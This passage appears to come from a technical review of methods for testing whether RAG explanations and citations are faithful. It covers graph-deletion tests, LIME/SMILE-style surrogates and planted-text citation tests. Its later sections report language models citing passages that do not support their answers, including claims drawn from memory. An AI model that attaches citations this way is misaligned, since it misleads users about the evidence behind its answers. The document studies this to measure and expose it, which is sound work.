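- **Parametric leakage:** the answer is correct in DEL-OFF, so the model can produce it without retrieval.
- **Retrieval-mediated correctness:** the answer is correct in DEL-ON but not in DEL-OFF, so retrieval helped to recover it.
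- **Retrieval artifact:** the answer is correct in DEL-ON, but none of the retrieved entries is equivalent to the deleted fact.

Over 12,228 deletions, parametric leakage was only 0.11%. The share of correct answers in DEL-ON was 0.7% with the database released with the model and 3.7% with small test databases that had one clean entry per fact. It rose to 13.6% when Raeesi and Roed added other facts that led to the same answer. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the system could still find that the seat of its government was Washington, D.C.

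The last two categories had almost identical rates, but this isn't independent confirmation. Raeesi and Roed prove that the two rates must be equal when there is no leakage and the deletion is complete. In that case, no equivalent entry is left to retrieve, so every correct DEL-ON answer falls into both categories. The name "artifact" is slightly misleading, because the triple about the seat of government is good evidence for the capital and serves as a backup route, like Nolan's citizenship.

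The retriever made such recoveries more likely because it returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. This behavior is realistic for testing whether a system forgets, but it makes the test less suitable for identifying which triple the model used before the deletion.

We shouldn't expect leakage to be this low in ordinary RAG systems, whose models have memorized many facts. The small model also answered only about 33% to 46% of questions correctly in FULL, so many deletions removed facts it had failed to use. An audit of explanations could report leakage separately for the questions the system originally answered correctly.

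### KGRAG-Ex and a medical example

Balanos and colleagues built a medical knowledge graph from a collection of articles for their system, KGRAG-Ex. For each question, the system finds the shortest path between the entities that the question mentions, turns the path into text and gives it to the model. It then removes parts of the path to see which ones affect the answer.

Their example asks how to classify the condition of a baby born with pulmonary hypoplasia (underdeveloped lungs) because of oligohydramnios (too little fluid in the womb), which missing kidneys had caused. The options are an association, a dysplasia, a sequence and a syndrome. The retrieved path has two triples, which share the entity PPHN (persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn, or high blood pressure in a baby's lungs):

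- (pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, PPHN)
- (PPHN, has risk factor, oligohydramnios)

| Removed from the path | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
| The entity PPHN | A sequence |
| The relation "has risk factor" | A sequence |
| The whole second triple | An association |

Doctors call this chain of effects the Potter sequence, so the original answer was wrong and two of the removals corrected it. Removing just the relation changed the answer, but removing the whole triple, including that relation, did not. If the model had needed the relation's information, removing the triple should have changed the answer too.

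Broken text is a plausible explanation for the pattern. Removing the node left one relation without an object and another without a subject, and removing the relation left two entities with nothing between them, while removing the whole triple left a normal statement. Random variation could also explain the pattern. Neither triple contains information about what makes a condition a sequence or an association, so it's unclear how the path could have supported any of the answers.

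KGRAG-Ex presents PPHN to the user as the most important condition for answering the question, because removing it had the biggest impact. The example doesn't justify that much confidence. Removing an irrelevant part of the graph for comparison and repeating the runs several times would support the claim better.

Balanos and colleagues also compare the three kinds of removal on two sets of medical questions.

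| Question set | Total | Node | Edge | Whole triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

They conclude that removing whole triples generally has the strongest effect. But the three counts in each row add up to the total, so they look like shares of the answer changes, not change rates. If so, removing whole triples accounted for 57 of the 128 changes on MedMCQA, or 45%. Calculating a rate would also require the number of times each kind of removal was tried, since 57 changes in 100 attempts would be a much stronger effect than 57 in 1,000.

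The same problem affects their finding that diseases, symptoms and body parts were the most influential kinds of node. Diseases make up 31% of the nodes in the graph and symptoms 18%, so they would probably account for many of the changes even if every kind of node mattered equally.

### XGRAG and its evaluation

XGRAG scores a component's importance as one minus the cosine similarity between the answers with and without it. Before testing any component, XGRAG merges duplicate entities. The graph software it builds on combines only nodes with identical names, so "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch" can remain separate. Facts about the watch are then spread across three nodes, and if one is removed, the system can still use the other two.

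XGRAG links two entities if they have the same type and similar name embeddings, then merges each connected group into its best-connected node. On one story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", merging raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.71. The method risks merging different things when links form a chain, since A and C become one entity if both resemble B.

Li and colleagues compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex on questions about stories and trivia. F1 measures how well each method identifies the components that count as important. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is higher when the most important component is nearer the top of the method's list. The last three columns show how much the top parts of the method's list and the reference list overlap.

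| Method and unit removed | F1 | MRR | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGRAG, node | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| RAG-Ex, word | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| XGRAG, edge | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| RAG-Ex, sentence | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Removing nodes scored higher than removing words on every measure. Removing edges scored higher than removing sentences on F1 and MRR, tied on the top 30%, and scored lower on the top 10% and top 50%. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' claim that XGRAG also scored higher on every measure in this second comparison.

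A more basic problem is that the reference list ranks components by their similarity to the original answer, so it measures topical relevance. A high F1 therefore doesn't show that the model used the components a method identified, and a method can lose points for correctly detecting a triple that the model relied on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that semantic similarity may introduce bias, and recommend that future work use human annotations and stronger language models as judges.

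They also report that XGRAG's importance scores often correlate strongly with how well connected a node is. This only weakly supports the method. Removing a well-connected node deletes more triples, so a larger effect is likely in any case. The reported breakdown also includes only statistically significant correlations, and in a small graph a correlation has to be strong to be significant.

### Full, absent, random and compressed graphs

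In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) applied similar tests to an open-ended task. They gave three language models 100 problems in battery science and asked for a hypothesis that might solve each one. Every problem had its own graph of about 16 triples, which linked a failure to a possible intervention, its mechanism and the expected outcome.

The models received the full graph, no graph, a graph from another problem, a graph with its relation labels shuffled, or a small selection of triples. This design can separate the effects of relevant facts, extra text and correct relations, but only if the scores depend on whether the models use the graph.

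The Relation Fidelity Score doesn't do this well. It sorts the graph's relations into broad roles, such as mechanism, intervention and outcome, and looks for keywords for each role in the hypothesis:

Relation Fidelity Score = (roles with a matching keyword) / (roles in the graph).

The score counts "because" and "via" as signs of a mechanism, "coating" as a sign of an intervention, and "improve" as a sign of an outcome. Most scientific hypotheses contain words like these, whatever graph the model received. When the researchers hid the names of all the entities, Mistral-7B still scored 0.574, compared with 0.596 with the full graph. Replacing the real graph with one from another problem changed the score by 0.013 or less for all three models, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

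Shuffling the relation labels lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.187 and raised Mistral-7B's by 0.080. Gemini may have been using the relations, but a keyword score doesn't measure whether the model connected the right intervention to the right mechanism.

Another score, triple recall, measures the share of objects in the supplied graph that appear in the hypothesis. In a check with repeated runs, Llama-3.1-70B mentioned 86% of the objects from the real graph and 88% of those from an unrelated one. The model apparently tended to repeat whatever the prompt contained, so recall alone is weak evidence of whether a fact was useful.

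The same check was meant to show that differences between graphs were much larger than random variation. Sourav and colleagues report that, for Llama, the range between conditions was 18 times the variation within a condition. But that range includes the condition with no graph, which scores 0 by definition because it supplies no objects to mention. Without that condition, the range falls from 0.91 to 0.053, about the same as the within-condition variation of 0.050.

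For the compression results, the researchers compared hypotheses directly, using embedding distance. They ranked the triples by relevance and kept only the top few. With the top eight triples, about half the graph, Llama's hypotheses averaged a distance of 0.178 from those it wrote with the full graph, down from 0.383 with one triple. Eight triples chosen at random did just as well, at 0.177. For Mistral-7B, the distance was slightly smaller with eight random triples (0.108) than with the top eight (0.117).

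Random removal was also a useful control for claims that particular triples were necessary. Sourav and colleagues removed triples that connected major parts of the graph, which should matter if a triple's influence depends on its position. For all three models, removing these triples changed the hypothesis less than removing random ones. False triples gave clearer evidence that the models responded to content, because those contradicting central facts changed the hypotheses more than those contradicting less relevant facts.

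The paper concludes that these graphs contain many overlapping routes to similar hypotheses. This fits the data, although the models could also supply some of the missing content from memory. Either way, several different halves of a graph can pass a sufficiency test, so passing is weak evidence that the model used a particular half.

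## Fitting a simple model to many altered graphs

Removing one triple at a time can miss backup routes, but testing every combination becomes impractical as the graph grows, since five triples have 32 possible subsets and 200 have about 10⁶⁰. A compromise is to remove random groups of triples many times, then fit a simple model that predicts how much the answer changes based on which triples are missing. Researchers call this model a local surrogate because it imitates the system only for inputs similar to one original input. Its coefficients serve as importance scores, whereas Li and colleagues take each score from a single alteration.

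Take the model that knows nothing about Nolan and can answer "United Kingdom" from either his birthplace or his citizenship. Score the answer 1 if it stays the same and 0 if it changes, and fit a linear surrogate to all four combinations of the two triples:

answer score = 0.25 + 0.5 × birthplace + 0.5 × citizenship.

Each variable is 1 if the triple is present and 0 if it is missing. The surrogate shows that both triples matter, which removing one triple at a time does not. But its R² is only 0.67, because a sum can't represent the fact that either triple is enough on its own. The coefficients also don't show which triple the model used when both were present.

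### From LIME to SMILE

The best-known local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain single predictions by any classifier. LIME describes an input as a list of ones and zeros that record which parts are present. The *Inception* subgraph without its DiCaprio triple would be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The method removes random parts, records the classifier's output *f(z)* for each altered input *z*, and chooses the surrogate *g* that minimizes

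Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

*D* is the distance between the altered input and the original *x*. The weight falls as *D* grows, at a rate controlled by σ, so inputs close to the original count more. LIME also limits the number of parts with nonzero coefficients so that people can read the result.

The choice of σ can change the explanation. In the example with two routes, only the graph with neither triple is informative. If that graph gets almost no weight because it is the farthest from the original, both coefficients drop towards 0 and the surrogate no longer identifies either route.

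Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on new posts from the same collection, but LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. Discoveries like this make surrogates attractive, and this one didn't require access to the classifier's internals.

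They also warned that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing users the result. In one of their timing examples, 5,000 samples took under three seconds with a small classifier on a laptop. With a language model, every sample requires generating another answer, so later methods use far fewer samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME surrogate involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

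In *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023) tried to make LIME more stable by changing how it measures distance. SMILE generates a small set of random variations of the original input and another for each altered input. It then measures how far each altered input's set is from the original's with a statistical distance, usually Wasserstein (WD), and weights the altered input with the same kind of formula as LIME, exp(−WD²/σ²).

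One test used a model built to trick explanation methods into highlighting an unrelated feature. LIME gave that feature 99.6% of the total importance, SMILE 32.1%, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, 24.9%. SMILE was therefore much harder to fool than LIME, but easier to fool than SHAP. In another test, which repeated the explanation of a known mathematical function 20 times, SMILE's results were stable and LIME's were less so.

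### The steps of KG-SMILE

KG-SMILE (September 2025) applies this approach to knowledge graphs. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues built a diabetes graph from a biomedical question set, kept its ten largest connected parts, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions from it. For each question, the method:

1. records the answer with the full graph;
2. removes randomly chosen triples and asks again, 20 times in all;
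3. scores how similar each new answer is to the original, using cosine similarity, Wasserstein distance, "inverse" Wasserstein distance or a combination;
4. weights each altered graph by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original graph;
5. fits a linear model that predicts answer similarity from the removals, using either ordinary weighted regression or Bayesian ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards 0;
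6. treats the coefficients as importance scores and colors the graph accordingly.

The team tried between 10 and 120 alterations and chose 20 as the best balance between accuracy and efficiency. The method as described doesn't use SMILE's sets of small variations, so it compares embeddings of single answers and graphs.

### Problems in the printed equations

Several of the paper's equations don't match this procedure. The formula for Wasserstein distance pairs items by position, so an answer that only reorders the same facts could look changed.

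The weighting formula is the reverse of LIME's. The paper gives the weight as exp(−C²/σ²), where *C* is the cosine similarity between the two graphs. LIME puts a distance in that position. With σ = 1, and 1 − C as the distance, the weights are:

| Similarity to the original graph (C) | Weight as printed | Weight using distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

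The printed formula gives the least weight to the graphs most like the original. The paper presents the method as an extension of SMILE and LIME. It doesn't argue for favoring heavily altered graphs, although someone could, since those are the graphs that expose backup routes.

KG-SMILE's printed regression also puts the weights in the wrong place. It multiplies the predictors by them and leaves them out of the loss, whereas LIME multiplies each squared error by its weight, so the weight affects how much a sample counts. In KG-SMILE's version, a triple with a coefficient of 0.5 would contribute 0.18 to the prediction for a graph with weight 0.37 and 0.39 for a graph with weight 0.78, so the coefficient no longer measures one consistent effect. The formula for weighted R² similarly uses a weighted mean but omits the weights from both sums.

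Zeinab Dehghani, who co-wrote the KG-SMILE paper, also wrote *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a thesis from the same month about gSMILE, a related method for prompts. The thesis gives the standard version of each formula, with a minimum over pairings, a weight that falls with distance, and weights inside the loss and R². KG-SMILE's software may use the standard versions too, but anyone who builds the method from the KG-SMILE paper alone will get something different.

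### Why a perfect fit is uninformative

The paper's main fidelity result is a weighted R² of about 1 for every similarity metric and both kinds of regression. This number measures how well the surrogate model fits.

For linear regression, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues report a weighted squared loss of 6.65 × 10⁻³³ with cosine similarity and 1.57 × 10⁻³¹ with inverse Wasserstein. Both losses are rounding error, so they can't rank the metrics. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and the gap between 1 and the next number they can store is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. An error of about twice that size, squared, is roughly 10⁻³¹. The paper's five mean losses for linear regression are also all whole multiples of 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶, the gap between stored numbers just below 1. The researchers describe choosing inverse Wasserstein as accepting a negligible increase in loss in exchange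 for better explanations, but these losses show no real increase.

A surrogate can fit its samples perfectly without capturing what affects the model's answers. Suppose an evaluator uses three samples to fit an intercept and two coefficients, one for Nolan's birthplace and one for the DiCaprio triple. Even if neither triple affects the model and the answers differ only through random changes in wording, the three parameters can match the three samples exactly.

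| Graph | Answer similarity, first run | Answer similarity, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Both triples present | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Birthplace removed | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DiCaprio removed | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The first run gives

similarity = 0.81 + 0.07 × birthplace + 0.12 × DiCaprio,

which reproduces all three values exactly. The second gives

similarity = 0.82 + 0.13 × birthplace + 0.05 × DiCaprio,

which is also exact. R² is 1 both times, but the more important triple is DiCaprio in the first run and birthplace in the second. A fourth graph would expose the problem. With both triples removed, the first surrogate predicts a similarity of 0.81. If the measured value is 0.91, the error of 0.10 is about as large as the effects that the surrogate claims to have found.

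KG-SMILE could have had the same problem if its surrogate had about 20 coefficients, as many as it had samples. Nearly constant answer similarities would also make the losses tiny, and some software reports an R² of 1 when the values are exactly constant. Many of the 20 altered graphs could also have been repeats, and ten coefficients can fit ten distinct graphs perfectly, however often each appears.

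In one of the Bayesian fits, R² was 0.99999998 and adjusted R², which penalizes extra coefficients, was 0.99999996. If the adjustment followed the paper's printed formula with 20 samples, the surrogate had between 6 and 12 predictors. The squared loss for the same fit implies that the similarity scores were not constant, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. These results make the first two causes look less likely, but they rely on the last digit of rounded numbers and on a paper with errors in its other equations. The paper doesn't report the number of coefficients or the raw similarities, which would have identified the cause.

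Dehghani's thesis shows what less perfect fits look like. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", gSMILE removed words and had these weighted R² values:

| Altered prompts | OpenAI GPT | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Dehghani suggests that too many alterations may dilute interpretability. A simpler reading is that the fit with 32 samples overstated how much a linear model can explain, and that more samples gave a more realistic estimate. Overfitting is probably not the whole reason, because adjusted R² also fell, from 0.64 to 0.41 for GPT. Some of the change could be chance, since there was only one prompt.

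### The case for inverse Wasserstein

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues prefer inverse Wasserstein distance. They say it captures differences between distributions, while cosine similarity measures only the angle between embeddings. They expect it to detect rare but influential nodes better, since knowledge graphs have a few dense clusters and many sparse entities. They also say that cosine similarity may generalize poorly to new alterations, and that ordinary Wasserstein distance tends to pick out nodes with the opposite influence.

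The last point is probably just a matter of sign. Removing an important triple increases the distance between answers and decreases their similarity, so the coefficients are reversed. The Bayesian results support this reading, since all five losses for ordinary Wasserstein match those for the inverse version to three digits. We would expect this if "inverse" means one minus the distance, because both versions would then contain the same information and an evaluator could flip the signs. A nonlinear conversion such as 1/(1 + D) would almost certainly have given different losses.

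The argument about rare nodes concerns the shape of the graph, but KG-SMILE compares graphs with cosine similarity and uses inverse Wasserstein to compare answers. The claim about new alterations could be true, but the paper reports no test on alterations that weren't used to fit the surrogate. If the software follows the printed formula, which pairs items by position, the score doesn't compare distributions.

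The thesis has slightly better evidence for Wasserstein. With about 30 altered prompts, using it for both prompts and answers gave a weighted R² of 0.71, compared with 0.32 for cosine similarity. However, this result comes from one prompt and was scored on the samples used for fitting. A score that is easier to predict is also not necessarily a better measure of what the model used. Answer length, for example, might be very predictable but would be a poor measure of whether the answer's meaning had changed.

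### Results on ten diabetes questions

To test whether KG-SMILE highlights the right nodes, the team labeled the nodes that should matter for each of ten questions. They calculated the AUC, the chance that a node labeled as relevant gets a higher score than one that isn't. The average AUC was 0.878 at temperature 0 and 0.744 at temperature 1.

At temperature 0, six questions had a perfect AUC, two had 0.89, and two had 0.50, which is no better than guessing. One of the questions at 0.50 was about which lifestyle changes best prevent a form of neonatal diabetes, and a graph of biomedical associations may not contain the answer. At temperature 1, the AUC was lower for eight questions and the same for two, which is fairly convincing evidence that it falls at the higher temperature. The team attributes the drop to the model drifting away from the retrieved facts. Random variation in the answers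 would also lower the AUC, because the surrogate would be fitting some of that noise.

The paper's text also gives AUCs of 0.89 and 0.56 at temperature 1 for two drug questions that are missing from its table of ten.

*Geo-SMILE* (2026), which extends SMILE to spatial data, notes that a benchmark by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues scored attributions against a known reference. In KG-SMILE, the reference is a judgment about which nodes are relevant to the question. A method that highlighted the glucose node for "What is glucose binding?" would therefore get a perfect score even if the model had answered from parametric memory.

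To measure stability, the team added one triple to the graph and computed the Jaccard overlap between the explanations before and after the change. The table shows how many of the ten tests had each result.

| Jaccard overlap | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.91** | **0.91** |

The paper concludes that explanations are more stable at temperature 0. The overlap was higher at temperature 0 in five tests, equal in four and lower in one. The averages are the same because the overlap in the one lower test was only 0.10, which the paper doesn't discuss. In that test, the new triple linked insulin-like growth factor receptor binding to type 1 diabetes. One of the ten questions is about what this kind of binding is associated with. If the test used that question, the new triple was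 relevant evidence, and a faithful explanation might well have changed. Oddly, though, the overlap for the same triple was 1.00 at temperature 1.

The high overlaps may also be easy to achieve. An overlap of 0.90 requires the two explanations to share at least nine items. If the items are the ten parts of the graph, each explanation includes nearly all of them.

### A faithfulness score that doesn't test use

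To measure faithfulness, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues correlate the AUC for each of the ten prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on external benchmarks. They interpret a strong correlation as evidence that the explanations are faithful.

The paper reports two different sets of results:

| Temperature | Correlation in the text | Correlation in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.933 | 0.976 |
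| 1 | 0.070 | 0.846 |

The discrepancy at temperature 1 matters because a correlation of 0.070 indicates almost no relationship and 0.846 indicates a strong one. Ten prompts are also very few for estimating a correlation. At temperature 0, eight of the AUCs were between 0.89 and 1, so the correlation depends mostly on the two prompts at 0.50.

Even a reliable correlation between accuracy and AUC would not show that the model used the highlighted nodes, because easy questions alone could produce it. When a question is easy, the model is more likely to answer correctly, possibly from memory, and the relevant node is more likely to be obvious. Accuracy and AUC would then rise together whether or not the model used the graph. Conversely, if a model gets a question wrong because it relied on an irrelevant triple, an explanation that correctly highlights this triple gets a low AUC.

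### Making the surrogate more reliable

The most useful change would be to score the surrogate on altered graphs that it was not fitted to. An evaluator could fit it to 100 altered graphs and report R² on another 50, with no graph in both sets. Adding a coefficient to the surrogate can't lower in-sample R², but it can lower held-out R², which goes below 0 if the surrogate predicts worse than a simple average. Comparing the metrics this way would have fairly tested the case for inverse Wasserstein.

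The surrogate also needs many more distinct samples than coefficients. For example, 20 samples can't determine a separate effect for each of 200 retrieved triples. The evaluator can reduce the number of coefficients by grouping triples, perhaps keeping each triple in the stated path separate and dividing the rest into a few groups. The result is worth comparing with a surrogate that uses only the number of missing triples, since Tong and colleagues found that such a model predicted the effect of joint removals better than one-at-a-time scores did.

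Running the system several times on the same altered graph shows how much of the variation is noise. Suppose the answer similarities have a variance of 0.010 across all runs and 0.004 across repeated runs of the same graph. A surrogate can then be expected to explain at most 60% of the variance in new single runs, so a held-out R² of 0.55 would be very good and a value near 1 would suggest a mistake. KG-SMILE's paper reports that answers varied little over 50 runs but gives no figures. The thesis reports that, over ten repeats of the gSMILE procedure with 64 alterations, the coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.005 for GPT, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for LLaMA.

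The evaluator should keep graph alterations that have no clear effect. gSMILE discards alterations whose effect on the output is not statistically significant, but an unchanged answer is evidence that the missing parts were unnecessary. Discarding these cases makes the model look more sensitive to alterations than it is.

Scoring an explanation means comparing the coefficients of the triples in its stated path with those of the other retrieved triples. If the path's triples have clearly larger coefficients across repeated fits, with good held-out R², the path probably influenced the answer. If Nolan's citizenship has a large coefficient and the explanation mentions only his birthplace, the explanation is probably incomplete.

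## Testing whether citations were attached after the answer

The tests so far alter the evidence and look for a change in the answer. To test a citation, an evaluator can instead make a change that should affect neither the answer nor the citation. If the citation changes, the model may be choosing citations by matching words rather than tracking which source it used for the answer.

### The planted-text test

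In the version that Khan and Bhuyan used, the test has three steps:

1. Give the model a question and five passages, and ask for an answer with one citation per sentence.
2. Copy a few words from one sentence of the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. Ask again and see whether the model now cites that passage for the same claim.

The passage that the model originally cited stays in the prompt, so a good source is still available.

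One of Khan and Bhuyan's questions was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about Ledger that mentions the role. Another passage summarized the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

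### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test in December 2024. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to base its answers on documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each. The planted text was usually two to four tokens long.

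| Passage that received the planted text | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common. The two higher rates are hard to interpret, partly because Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, as in one of their examples, where the title *The Choice* has three. The model could therefore cite the altered passage while keeping its original citation, and the rates don't show whether the model added a citation or moved the original one.

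The rates also count only the reruns in which the original statement reappeared, which was 63% to 70% of them. For random passages, the statement reappeared for 936 of 1,344 questions, and the 12% is 116 of those 936. Khan and Bhuyan object to this filter because the planted words often reappear anyway. In their own runs with nothing planted, the model still used those words in 60% to 74% of answers, since it had written them in the first place.

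### The no-planting control

Khan and Bhuyan's main improvement was to subtract the citations that would have occurred without the planted text:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | text planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted).

The second term is 0 when the altered passage is one of the five that the model received but did not cite. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. Because the model always chose the most likely next token, it would then repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim.

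Tests that use random passages need extra runs with nothing planted, because replacing a retrieved passage with one from another question could change the citations by itself. In those runs, the models cited the random passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If an evaluator counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the base model's results are:

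| Question set | Cited after planting | Cited with nothing planted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58/69 (84.1%) | 69/69 (100%) | −15.9 points |
| QAMPARI | 97/123 (78.9%) | 123/123 (100%) | −21.1 points |
| HAGRID | 50/61 (82.0%) | 61/61 (100%) | −18.0 points |
| RAGTruth | 558/623 (89.6%) | 623/623 (100%) | −10.4 points |

The test selected only passages that the original answers had cited, so the control rate is 100% and any change to the answer can only lower the citation rate. Rates of 79% to 90% are therefore weaker evidence of severe post-rationalization than they appear, and the negative differences don't mean that planted text makes citation less likely.

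Khan and Bhuyan got a more sensible result from a stricter count, which checked only the citation on the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original claim. The altered passage gained citations in 10.6% to 19.7% of cases after subtracting the control, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation on the same statement, so the 100% control does not invalidate their 55% result.

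The control is 0 by construction only if the model also gives the same output every time. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 regenerate 120 answers from identical inputs, and whether it cited a particular document changed in 15% of them. Such a model will sometimes cite a passage in the second run that it didn't cite in the first, even with nothing planted, so the control needs repeated runs, as removal tests do.

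### How often the citations moved

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning. Training rewarded Search-R1 and ReSearch for correct final answers, and R-Search for steps in its search as well. Because all three agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their differences from it come from the additional training. All four models received the same passages and could not search for more.

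The table shows the attributable rate when the planted text went into a supplied passage that the model had not cited.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for the first three sets, which all use Wikipedia, at about one citation in seven. The base model's counts add up to 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The rate is lower on RAGTruth, which has web text and longer answers, but the study can't show which of these explains the difference. Because the rate varies between question sets, a rate from one set is not a general property of a model.

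None of the agents clearly improved on the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search's rate was also higher on the other three sets, but the RAGTruth increase was not significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted text in random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

This makes sense because an agent that answers correctly gets the same reward even if it cites the wrong passage, so training doesn't encourage accurate citation.

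However, the result does not rule out a modest benefit. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. A drop that large would have halved the base model's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and removed about three-quarters of it on QAMPARI. It was impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate started at 2.9%, although the larger sample there made smaller differences detectable.

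The test also differed from the setting the agents had trained in. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The models' rates therefore come from different sets of claims. Khan and Bhuyan had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the data.

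### What a moved citation shows

In the Heath Ledger example, the planted words moved the citation, which is good evidence that the model's choice of citation is sensitive to wording. It is weaker evidence that the model didn't use the passage it originally cited, because the model could have chosen that citation by matching words and still have taken the answer from the passage.

| Where the answer came from | How the model chose the citation | Was the original citation faithful? | Would it move? |
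|---|---|---|---|
| The Ledger passage | By matching words | Yes | Probably |
| The Ledger passage | By checking support | Yes | Probably not |
| Parametric memory | By matching words | No | Probably |
| Parametric memory | By checking support | No | Probably not |

The first row counts as faithful because Wallat and colleagues' definition depends on whether the passage affected the statement, not on how the model chose the citation. The last row describes a model that answers from memory and then carefully finds a passage to support the answer. The test would miss this clear case of post-rationalization.

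An evaluator who calls the original citation unfaithful has to assume that models which match words also tend to answer from memory, and the test provides no evidence for this. Calling the new citation unfaithful requires a weaker assumption, which Wallat and colleagues state, that inserting the text doesn't change what the model bases its answer on. Khan and Bhuyan's rates are therefore better read as the share of citations that a few planted words can move than as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

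Even the new citation may be legitimate, because Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer using only the passages, and the plot summary contained part of the answer after they planted the words. A reader could also easily complete "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a text about Batman and the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the summary could count as following instructions, and they have not checked a sample of cases by hand. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, so position may have contributed.

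As a further control to help with both problems, an evaluator could plant an equally long phrase with a different name, such as "Tom Hanks plays the", in the same place. If the citation moved just as often, the added text would be causing the move for some reason other than a match with the claim.

Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components of Llama-3.1-8B that promote citations, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with a negligible effect on whether answers were correct. But on HotpotQA, where questions need several documents, amplifying the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. They did not map how the model produces its answers, so it is still unknown how far the two processes overlap.

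### Changing the fact instead of the wording

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where an answer came from. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. They classified the claim as coming from the passages if the model then gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original value.

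In one case, the date of *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed to 1952 in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three passages that no longer contained that date.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
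| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four largest models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of where a claim came from.

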